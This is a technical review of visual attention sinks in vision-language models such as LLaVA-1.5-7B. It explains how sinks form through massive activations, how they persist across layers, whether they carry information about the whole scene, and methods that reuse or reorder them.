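# Visual attention sinks in vision-language models: where they form, whether they persist, and what use can be made of them

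## How a language model attends to an image, and what an attention sink is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes in an image along with text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph or count the cups on a table. Text draws on the image through attention, an operation that gives each earlier part of the input a numerical weight and mixes the parts in proportion to those weights. The weights form a heat map when laid over the image, and many researchers treat that map as a record of which parts of the image the model used. In many models, however, a few patches of the image, called visual attention sinks, receive high weights whatever the question is, and often they show only background. Researchers first found attention sinks in text-only models, and most of what they know about the mechanism comes from those models.

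### From pixels to image tokens

A vision-language model might be given a photograph of a cup on a table and the question "What colour is the cup?" *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical model as having a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

The vision encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 336 by 336 image cut into 14 by 14 patches gives 576. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in which every patch can exchange information with every other, so the output vector for a patch of the cup reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. The projector, a learned mapping, then converts each output vector into an image token, which is a vector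 in the form that the language model uses for words.

The language model also splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Kang and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with the system instructions, followed by the image tokens, the user's question, and the answer as it is generated. A stack of decoder layers processes this sequence under a causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

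Every later token can therefore attend to the first token. Because the question comes after the image, it cannot change the image tokens. At each layer, their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the cup or the table. If one patch draws attention under every question, the first place to look for the reason is the patch's own vector.

### Attention inside a decoder layer

Each token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, one per dimension. In each decoder layer, an attention block adds an update computed from this token and earlier ones. A feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, then adds another. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

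Most current models rescale the hidden state h with a root-mean-square norm before passing it to a block. The norm divides h by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. A very large hidden state therefore enters the block at about the same overall size as a modest one.

The attention block contains many attention heads working side by side, each with its own learned matrices. From the rescaled hidden state of each token, a head computes three shorter vectors. The query represents what the current token is matching for, the key is what queries are compared with, and the value is the content that the token passes on. For token i, a head computes

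$$
\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j ,
$$

where q, k and v are the query, key and value and d_k is the length of the key vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by √d_k, is a score. The function on the left, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A final matrix combines the outputs of all heads into the update. An attention map shows the weights α from a text token to the image tokens, arranged on the patch grid and often averaged over heads. The values v do not appear in it.

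### Why weights that sum to one produce sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. Yet many heads do a narrow job and have no useful update to make on most inputs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) collects two examples from earlier work. One head in the language model Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B spreads its weights in varied patterns over computer code but puts them on the first token in Wikipedia text.

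Although a head's attention weights sum to one, its output can be close to zero if nearly all the weight falls on a token with a tiny value vector. Suppose the word "colour" attends over four tokens, including itself, through a head that has nothing to contribute. This example uses invented numbers and two-dimensional value vectors.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
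| Start token | 6 | 403.4 | 0.984 | (0.02, −0.01) |
| Wall patch | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 | (2, 1) |
| Cup patch | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (−1, 2) |
| "colour" | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 | (1, −2) |

The output is about (0.04, −0.01), a vector of length 0.04. Without the start token, the other three tokens share all the weight. The output grows to (1.11, −0.11), nearly thirty times as long, and the head adds a useless mixture of wall, cup and word. If the start token is restored and a different query raises the cup's score to 9, the cup takes 95% of the weight and the output becomes (−0.95, 1.90), close to the cup's own value. So the start token takes most of the weight unless another token matches the query strongly.

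The table also shows that a token's weight can be a poor guide to how much it contributes. The start token has about 148 times the weight of the wall patch, but the vector it supplies is only about one and a half times as long.

Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention must form a sink to solve one kind of task, in which a model outputs the average of the preceding content at a marked trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put almost all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. If much of the weight at one of these positions fell on content tokens, the head could output zero only by shrinking their values to almost nothing, which would leave it no content to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. The constraint disappears if the weights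 need not sum to one. Ran-Milo constructed a layer with unnormalised weights that solves the task exactly and gives the first token no weight. The proof does not establish that every sink in a trained model exists to perform this task.

### Text sinks and massive activations

The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on endless text, and to save memory they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. On one long book, this gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity of 5,158, where higher perplexity means worse prediction of the next token. When they also kept the first four tokens, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to the sum-to-one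 rule, and said that it occurs at the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. A text sink is a sink of this kind, at or near the start of the text.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) clarified how a sink token differs internally from other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they found single activation values above 2,600, where the median magnitude was 0.2. These massive activations occurred in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Their working definition of a massive activation requires a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

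Setting four of these values to zero where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. So the model depends on these values, but they hold almost no information about the particular input and behave like a bias, the constant term in a linear equation.

The first token gets a high score even though its key is unusually short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the key's direction. A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, and in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key points close to the direction of other tokens' queries, whatever those tokens are. The key therefore also acts as a bias, adding a roughly constant amount to the score. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained small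 language models with an extra learned key in each head and fixed that key's value vector at zero. The sink moved to the extra key, with 73% of heads giving it an average weight above 0.3 and none giving the first token that much. The model predicted text as well as one without the extra key, so a sink can evidently work without adding anything to the head's output.

The root-mean-square norm divides a hidden state by its root mean square, so when two entries are enormous, all the others shrink towards zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that different tokens with massive activations come out of this step as almost the same vector, so a head computes almost the same key for each. In the models they studied, one or two early blocks write the large values into the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them. Mao, Chen and colleagues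 (2026) have since found, in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, that a single dimension in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether the large values appear.

But massive activations can be made much smaller without making sinks much less common. The same 2026 work on spikes and sinks trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalisation. An extra norm on each block's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the proportion of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the norm with a bounded function applied to each entry cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the proportion of sinks to 61.0%. Massive activations often lead to sinks and are a convenient way to find them, but a search for large values could miss sinks that arise some other way.

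### Sinks in vision encoders

In a language model, the causal mask lets every later token attend to the first token, which can attend to none of them. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so no patch is in that position, but outliers still form. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors output by the encoder DINOv2 had roughly ten times the usual length. Most came from patches in uniform background that closely resembled their neighbours.

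Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what the outliers contained. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 22.8% of the time from an outlier and 41.7% of the time from a normal patch. Outliers were more useful for classifying the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with one outlier and 17.1% with one normal patch. They concluded that the encoder reuses redundant patches to store information about the entire image. When they retrained the encoder with a few extra learned tokens, which they named registers, the outlier patches disappeared. Later designs have adopted registers, including *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer that has four by default.

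Sun and colleagues soon challenged the idea that registers store information about the image. In their 2024 paper on massive activations, they found such activations in DINOv2 and in CLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with captions. They also took DINOv2 models with registers and replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This erased anything a register could have stored about a particular image, yet the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet classification stayed at 87.0%. They argue that registers act as biases, as text sinks do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) offers some support for this view. In its experiments, one constructed token closely approximated the combined effect of four trained registers on the other tokens, which suggests that the registers mainly hold large activations.

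The two findings can both be true. Darcet and colleagues showed that outlier patches contain information about the whole image, while Sun and colleagues showed that a classifier can do without this information when it is in registers. A vector can contain information that later computation doesn't use, and a language model that receives the encoder's patches might use information that an image classifier does not.

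### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies. The idle-head explanation has held up well. Researchers have found small value vectors on sink tokens in older text models, vision transformers and current language models, and sinks shrink or vanish when training relaxes the sum-to-one rule. One remedy is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between zero and one so that the head can switch off directly. In one set of experiments, gating cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The language models Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design, so some new models may not have strong sinks.

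There is less agreement on what sinks are for. Some of the surveyed work holds that a sink limits how much tokens mix, which would otherwise make their vectors too alike. Other work treats it as a fixed reference point for the remaining vectors. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idle position with a staging area, where a model stores information for later use. Su and colleagues also list the shrinking of value vectors during training as unexplained. Their definition requires a sink token to be uninformative, but whether this is true of sinks in images is still disputed. It is safer to define an attention sink as a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the content of the query, and to leave open what information it carries.

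In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the question in seven vision-language models whose layers all attend to the full input. The text sink alone took between 40% and 65% of it. The image tokens and the remaining text share the rest, and visual sinks, which Kang and colleagues described in 2025, take part of the image's share. People use the attention on the image in at least three ways. They read the attention map to explain an answer or choose a region to enlarge. They prune the image tokens with the least attention to save computation. They also shift weight towards the image so that the model describes fewer objects that are not there. A patch of wall with a high weight can mislead someone reading the map, survive pruning in place of a piece of the cup, and take the extra weight meant for the cup. The harm depends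 on whether the patch passes on almost nothing, like the start token in the table, or something about the scene that the answer needs.

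## Visual sinks as surplus attention: the 2025 finding of early onset and persistence

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open vision-language model whose language component is derived from LLaMA2-7B. Its attention maps for the words "knife" and "cup" both give high weight to the same few image patches, though these patches show no knife. Kang and colleagues found this pattern for words in the instructions, the question and the model's answers. Other researchers had noticed in 2024 that some image tokens attract attention whatever the word is, but the cause was unknown. Because the patches stay the same when the word changes, Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the image tokens. They concluded that these tokens are attention sinks of the kind already known from text, that they appear early in the network and persist to its end, and that the attention they receive is surplus.

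### The same dimensions as the text sink

For the question "Is there a clock in this image?", the hidden state of the first text token had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as it does in LLaMA2-7B. An irrelevant image token with a high attention weight also had massive activations in these dimensions, while an image token relevant to the question did not.

Fine-tuning turned LLaMA2-7B into the chat model Vicuna-1.5-7B, and training on images and text turned that into LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two dimensions survived both rounds of training. Kang and colleagues call them sink dimensions, and found that in other vision-language models, too, the visual sinks have the same sink dimensions as the first text token. A match on two dimensions out of 4,096 is very unlikely to be chance, so this is good evidence that visual sinks arise from a mechanism inherited from the language model. It does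 not explain why one patch of wall becomes a sink and its neighbour does not, and Kang and colleagues left open how training leads to particular patches becoming sinks.

### What the relative-activation rule measures

To find sinks automatically, they gave each token a score. For a hidden state x with D dimensions and a set S of sink dimensions, the score is

$$
\phi(x)=\max_{d\in S}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}} .
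$$

The relative-activation rule scores an image token by dividing its value in a sink dimension by the root mean square of its whole hidden state. The token is a visual sink at a given layer if the hidden state entering that layer scores at least 20. The root-mean-square norm does the same division before each block, so the score is also the size of the sink-dimension entry that the attention block receives, apart from a learned factor.

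Squaring the score and dividing by D gives a more intuitive quantity:

$$
\frac{\phi(x)^2}{D}=\max_{d\in S}\frac{x_d^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2} .
$$

Squaring the score and dividing by the number of dimensions gives the share of the token's squared length that lies in a single dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, a score of 20 means a share of 400/4,096, or about 9.8%, compared with 0.024% for an average dimension. The highest possible score is 64, which means one dimension holds all of the squared length. In the clock example, Kang and colleagues measured a score of 5.8 for the relevant image token, a share of 0.8%. The irrelevant image token and the first text token both scored between 51.6 and 54.7, a share of 65% to 73%.

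Because the hidden size differs between models, a fixed threshold of 20 asks for a slightly different share in each:

| Vision-language model | Sink dimensions | Hidden size | Share at a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1415, 2533 | 4,096 | 9.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B, VILA-13B | 2100, 4743 | 5,120 | 7.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 458, 2570 | 3,584 | 11.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 3584 | 4,096 | 9.8% |

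The score is a ratio, so it indicates little about an activation's absolute size. In their work on massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and 1,507 in magnitude. A hidden state with those values in its two sink dimensions, and little else, scores about 55, and halving both values barely changes the score. A token reaches a score of 20 once its value in a sink dimension is about 21 times the root mean square of its other entries. If that root mean square is 0.5, a value of 10.5 is enough, whereas the absolute-activation rule from the text literature requires more than 100. The difference may matter outside the models for which Kang and colleagues designed the ratio rule. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that the ratio rule labels far too many tokens as sinks in audio-visual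 models.

Kang and colleagues based the threshold of 20 on 100 questions from MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning about images. They plotted each image token's score against the attention it received from the text. The tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with scores below 20 and one with scores above it.

The rule selects image tokens with an outsized value in a sink dimension, and some of these receive very little attention. Kang and colleagues ignored those on the grounds that a token with a low attention weight can contribute little. On average, though, the selected tokens do draw attention. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) measured attention from the output tokens of LLaVA over 1,000 pairs of images and questions. Sinks that emerge in the language model received 1.27% each, about eight times the 0.15% that each ordinary image token received.

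### Onset at layer 2

Kang and colleagues found that the massive activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B appear at layer 2 and are still present at layer 20. They also counted the visual sinks in every layer on MME and found that sinks appear in the early layers and persist until the last.

The text sink in the parent model, LLaMA2-7B, also begins at layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracked that model's first token and found that the length of its hidden state and the attention it receives jump together at around that layer.

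Kang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that feed-forward blocks in the early layers write the massive activation into the hidden state and residual connections carry it onward. They based this on Cancedda's work with text-only models in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), which measured what each block adds to the first token's hidden state. The feed-forward block that creates the sink vector is in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B and the fourth layer of LLaMA2-13B. In the 13B model, the vector lies almost entirely in directions that have little effect on the prediction of the next word, so the model can carry it through the middle layers without changing its output much.

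The massive activation persists because no block in the middle of the network cancels it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues found that the values these blocks add to the sink dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation already there.

They also worked out why so few tokens get one. For a token that develops massive activations, the output of the second layer's feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B is approximately

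$$
F_d(h)\approx\lambda_d\,(s\cdot h)^2
$$

in each sink dimension d, where h is the normalised hidden state, s is a direction of unit length and λ is a very large constant for that dimension. All the sink dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why they spike together. Normalised hidden states all have about the same length, so the output depends on the angle between h and s. A token whose cosine with s is 0.9 gets 81 times the output of one whose cosine is 0.1. If image tokens follow the same formula, a patch becomes a sink because its hidden state happens to point close to s when it reaches this block.

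An intervention on LLaVA-1.5-7B itself supports this account. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that the hidden states of the visual sinks become much more similar to the first text token's hidden state after the second feed-forward block. When they made the sinks skip that block, both this similarity and the total attention on the sinks fell substantially. This is stronger evidence than a match in timing, because removing the proposed cause weakened the effect.

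The layer 2 figure comes from this one model, and onset can be later in others. It is at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, so LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same sink dimensions, probably has a later onset too. In Qwen3-8B, one of the text models that Sun and colleagues examined for their work on spikes, massive activations do not appear until layer 7 of 36. Early onset is likely to be widespread, but Kang and colleagues published the layer analysis for only one model and one dataset.

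### What persists

The visual results match the text results less closely at the end of the network than at the beginning. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels the text sink's massive activations. If the same block cancelled the massive activations on image tokens, few visual sinks should remain by the final layer. Kang and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the text findings and do not discuss this difference.

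One possible explanation is that the rule uses a ratio, so a token can still count as a sink after a block cancels most of its large value. For example, if a block cancels 98% of a value of 2,500, leaving 50, and the token's other entries have a root mean square of 1, the token still scores 39 and counts as a sink. Another possibility is that the late blocks cancel the text sink's values more completely than those of the image tokens. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

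A count of sinks also does not show which tokens it includes. Five sinks at layer 3 and five at layer 25 might be the same five patches or ten different ones. This matters for any comparison with audio-visual models, because the 2026 finding about those models concerns which tokens are sinks at each layer.

Turnover of this kind does occur in text models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found sinks that form in the middle layers, when particular feed-forward blocks turn a token's hidden state towards that of the main sink. Some of these sinks last for many layers and others for few, depending on the length of the vector that the block writes. The language model QwQ-32B has three levels of sink, and Qwen3-14B has six. The number of sinks per layer in such a model could stay steady while old sinks faded and new ones replaced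 them.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the evidence suggests that the same patches remain sinks throughout. The mechanism predicts this, since a large value stays on the token that received it. Sun and colleagues found that each of the three largest activations in LLaMA2-7B keeps its position across most of the middle layers. In LLaVA itself, Fan and colleagues took the five tokens most similar to the first text token just after the second feed-forward block and found that they remained among the most similar in later layers. The set is small, and similarity to the first token is not the same measure as the relative-activation rule, but this directly checks whether the tokens stay the same rather than how many there are. Kang and colleagues identified the sink dimensions for Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B but did not report how many sinks each layer has or which tokens they are.

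### Mostly in the background, like most of the image

Kang and colleagues expected visual sinks to occur mostly in uninformative places, because text sinks and the outliers in vision encoders do. They used Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects, and treated everything outside the main object as background.

On Pascal VOC, 90.5% of visual sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%, a difference of 3.2 points. In their conference slides, Kang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that visual sinks are mostly in the background, which is true, but it is also true of image tokens in general.

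The strongest evidence that sinks tend to fall in the background is how few fall on the main object. On Pascal VOC, 9.5% of sinks fell on the main object, against 17.1% of all image tokens, so a sink was a little over half as likely as an average token to be there. On MS-COCO it was about two-thirds as likely. "Background" here includes secondary objects, such as a second dog or a cup at the edge of the table. The location data therefore support a mild tendency, but they do not justify discarding a token merely because it lies outside the main object, or assuming that every sink is on an empty patch.

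### Blocking the sinks

The more direct evidence that attention to visual sinks is surplus comes from removing it. Kang and colleagues identified the visual sinks in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and blocked every text token from attending to them by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, so that the weights became zero. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens.

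They tested both versions on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the picture. Blocking the sinks had little effect on performance, but blocking random tokens lowered it significantly, even though an average image token receives much less attention than a sink.

Kang and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in the test. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the effect on its answers may not reflect a token's normal importance. The control also blocked a new random set of tokens at every layer, while the sinks are probably much the same tokens throughout. With eight tokens blocked in each of 30 layers, new draws would hit about a third of the 576 image tokens at least once. The random condition therefore disturbs a wide area of the image slightly, while the sink condition disturbs a few patches in almost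 every layer. Blocking one fixed random set in every layer would have been a fairer comparison.

The main result has held up under a different method, however. Fan and colleagues deleted the visual sinks from the input of the same model, so that neither the text nor the other image tokens could attend to them at any layer. The average score across general questions, text reading, object localisation and hallucination tests was 52.7 both before and after. The attention moved to the text sinks in the system prompt, which helps to explain why the loss is harmless, since a head that has no useful information to add can still put its weight there. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without its visual sinks when text sinks are available, but not that it could do without sinks altogether.

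Kang and colleagues also measured how much each image token adds to the text, without blocking anything. For text token i, image token j and one attention head, the contribution is

$$
c_{ij}=\left\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\right\rVert ,
$$

where α is the attention weight, x is the image token's hidden state as it enters the layer, and W is the matrix that turns this state into the head's update to the text token. The double bars denote length. The measure therefore combines the weight with the size of what the token passes on. Averaged over POPE, visual sinks contributed significantly less than image tokens in general.

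So the sinks have high weights but contribute little, which is only possible if the vectors they pass on are very small. If the eight-to-one ratio from *To Sink or Not to Sink* is a rough guide, a sink's vector must be less than about an eighth as long as an ordinary image token's. The first token in text models shows the same pattern, and this pattern is the best support for the view that visual sinks absorb surplus attention. Kang and colleagues therefore treated the weight on sinks as a spare "attention budget" and built a method that moves part of it to other image tokens.

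Neither measurement rules out that sinks affect the model's answers. A short vector can still change an answer if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The attention block stops text tokens from attending to a sink directly, but other image tokens could still attend to it and carry its information to the text. The block also begins only once a token scores 20, so the text could attend to the same patch in the first layers, before it became a sink. Both measurements also used POPE, where each question is about a single object. A patch that summarizes the whole scene might not help the model tell whether there is a fork on the table, but it could still help identify what kind of room the table is in.

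## Visual sinks as carriers of information about the whole scene

Kang and colleagues blocked attention only to image tokens with a massive activation in the language model's sink dimensions. LLaVA-1.5-7B has other image tokens that attract nearly as much attention without that activation. These tokens are outliers in its vision encoder, CLIP, like the patch vectors with large norms that Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, and they remain unusual after passing through the projector. They are encoder-born sinks, as distinct from decoder-born sinks, which become sinks only inside the language model. Luo and colleagues argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that encoder-born sinks summarise the whole scene and help the model answer questions that depend on it.

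### From the encoder into the language model

Luo and colleagues compared the length of each patch vector in CLIP with the attention that the language model gave the same patch while answering. Across 300 image-question pairs, most vectors had a length below 60, and only three to five per image exceeded 100. These received about seven times as much attention as the rest. In a larger sample, each encoder-born sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, close to the 1.27% for a decoder-born sink. In three other models, encoder-born sinks also received more attention than ordinary tokens, from about 3 times as much (InternVL2.5-4B) to 30 times as much (TinyLLaVA-3B).

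In the second-to-last layer of LLaVA's language model, the sinks that formed in the vision encoder had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues used none of these dimensions to identify sinks, so their rule would tend to miss these tokens, and their blocking test is weak evidence about them.

The language model seems to acquire the large values during training. Luo and colleagues tracked a 3-billion-parameter model and found no dominant dimension while only the projector was being trained. By step 400 of the next stage, which also trains the language model, one dimension had reached 44, and it stayed the largest from then on.

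### What encoder-born sinks contain

A token can receive high attention without being informative, as the start token in text models does. Luo and colleagues therefore tried to read the tokens' content. Using 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, they stopped all tokens from attending to image tokens, so that no information could pass between patches. They then ran each image token through every layer to see which words the model's output layer ranked highest. The words from encoder-born sinks were strongly associated with the main object, while other image tokens produced far fewer related words. Because the language model processed each token in isolation, this association must already have been in the encoder's output.

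They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the image from a vector inside the model. For each photograph, one probe received the average of the encoder's sink vectors and another received the average of five randomly chosen non-sink vectors. The table gives the accuracy for CLIP and SigLIP, another widely used encoder.

| Property | Chance | CLIP, non-sinks | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, non-sinks | SigLIP, sinks |
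|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the main object | 10.0% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Brightness of the scene | 25.0% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Number of objects | 25.0% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |

The sinks hold a good deal of information about what is in the picture and how bright it is, but very little about where things are. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) offers separate support by taking a summary of the whole image from the same kind of structure in a frozen encoder and using it to guide image generation.

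However, the comparison with five random tokens favors the sinks. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of LLaVA's image tokens are nearly the same in every image, and that deleting them raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7. Five random tokens will usually include one or two of these empty tokens, and others that miss the object. The probes show that a sink holds more information about the scene than a typical patch does, but they don't show that it holds any information missing from the hundreds of other patches combined.

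Luo and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They mapped which patches attend to a given token inside CLIP. Ordinary tokens received attention mainly from their neighbours, while sinks received it from across the whole foreground or background. They took this as a sign that sinks capture broad context. But information flows from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it, so the maps show that many patches read from a sink, not that the sink gathered information from them. A sink that only absorbed surplus attention would produce the same maps.

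### Putting the sinks to use

If the sinks hold a summary, they should help most with questions about the scene as a whole. Luo and colleagues took 600 questions from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question depended on the whole image. Global tasks had simple images, and local tasks had complex images and questions about details. They gave the language model either only the sinks that form in the encoder or only the other image tokens. The model did well on global tasks with only the sinks, and removing them improved its results on local tasks.

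This led to a method that needs no training. Because of the causal mask, most patches cannot attend to a sink near the end of the image. Moving the sinks to the front of the image tokens lets all the others attend to them. When Luo and colleagues tried this on six models, each improved on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points, or 2 to 18 more correct answers out of 1,000. The average over four general benchmarks rose by at most 0.42 points, and accuracy at reading text in images fell in three of the six models, by up to 1.2 points. The order does seem to matter in at least one model, InternVL2.5-4B, where moving the sinks to the end instead lowered the MathVista score from 62.9% to 60.2%.

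The second method, DIYSink, requires retraining. Its premise is that a single projector converts long sink vectors and ordinary patch vectors badly when it has to handle both. DIYSink therefore trains a separate projector for each group and then chooses how much of each group to use. In one version, the model reasons about the question and picks sinks, non-sinks or both. In the other, a small network assigns each group a weight based on the question.

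On the four general benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model built on the language model Phi-2 gained 5.79 points with learned weights. The other three models gained between 0.04 and 1.43 points, with LLaVA-7B gaining the least. Almost all of the largest improvement came from using two projectors rather than from choosing between the groups. On MME, the Phi-2 model rose from 1,455 to 1,679 with the two projectors alone and to 1,682 with the learned weights added. This is evidence that a shared projector handles the sinks poorly, but it is little evidence that learning when to use them helps.

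Luo and colleagues also ran the two-projector version of LLaVA-7B on each group of tokens separately:

| Test | Original model | Two projectors, all tokens | Sinks only | Non-sinks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object position (MME) | 133.3 | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| Code reasoning (MME) | 42.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Geometry (MathVista) | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| Algebra (MathVista) | 25.3 | 26.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
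| Logic (MathVista) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 68.9 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 35.8 | 36.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 |

The sinks alone are clearly useless for locating objects, but the results in their favour are harder to interpret. MME marks each of its tests out of 200, and random yes-or-no answers score about 75, so the sinks' 72.5 on code reasoning is no better than guessing, and the original model's 42.5 is worse. Many of the mathematics questions are multiple choice, so guessing could also account for much of the 20% to 30% scores there. A model that reads diagrams badly may also do better simply because it sees less of them. Running the same model with no image would show how much of the sink-only score comes from the sinks.

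### How the projector spreads a spike

In *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both encoder-born and decoder-born sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, calling them V-sinks and L-sinks. They counted an image token as an encoder-born sink if its value in CLIP's dimension 650 reached 60 just before the projector. They counted any other image token as a decoder-born sink if its value in dimension 2533, one of the language model's sink dimensions, reached 20. This threshold of 20 applies to the raw value, whereas the relative-activation rule applies the same number to a ratio. On average, an image had 2.6 encoder-born sinks, and about seven decoder-born sinks in each layer from layer 2 to the last.

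In CLIP, an encoder-born sink has one enormous entry. When it reaches the language model, the spike is gone and the whole vector is unusually long. The reason lies in the projector, which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. Leaving out constant terms, it turns the patch vector x into

$$
y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x),\qquad W_1x = a\,w_{650} + W_1r ,
$$

where a is the size of the spike, w₆₅₀ is the column of W₁ that dimension 650 multiplies, and r is the rest of the patch vector. The column has an entry for every output dimension, so the multiplication spreads the spike over all of them, and W₂ mixes them again. In a transformer layer, the residual connection would add x back to the result and preserve the spike. The projector has no such connection.

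A decoder-born sink leaves CLIP with no spike and an ordinary length. It gains its massive activation in the sink dimensions only inside the language model. The two types differ less sharply in other models. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines SigLIP with the language model Qwen2, Choi and colleagues found that future decoder-born sinks already have raised values in some encoder dimensions. By layer 4, both types have a massive activation in the same dimension of the language model.

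### Probing the sinks layer by layer

Luo and colleagues trained their probes on the encoder's output, so the probes could not show whether the information survives inside the language model. Choi and colleagues probed every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B using images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured solids. They averaged the hidden states separately for the encoder-born sinks, the decoder-born sinks and five ordinary tokens, and trained a probe on each average.

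| Property | What the probe had to predict | Sinks compared with ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of objects in the scene | Better, with the largest gap of the four |
| Size | Which of five size ranges the largest object falls in | Better |
| Colour | Which of eight colours are present | Better in early and middle layers; the gap narrows later |
| Shape | Which of three shapes are present | Better in early and middle layers; the gap narrows later |

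Accuracy for the sinks held steady or rose with depth on all four properties. This is more surprising for the decoder-born sinks, which resemble the text sink but keep information about the scene even after the massive activation appears. That activation occupies a few dimensions and leaves the values in the others in place.

But extracting information is easier for a probe than for an attention head. The probe works on the hidden state itself, and training can give small entries as much weight as they need. A head receives the hidden state only after the root-mean-square norm has shrunk those entries towards zero. Choi and colleagues also warn that a model may not use information that a probe can find. Comparing against five random ordinary tokens has the same weakness here as in the earlier probes.

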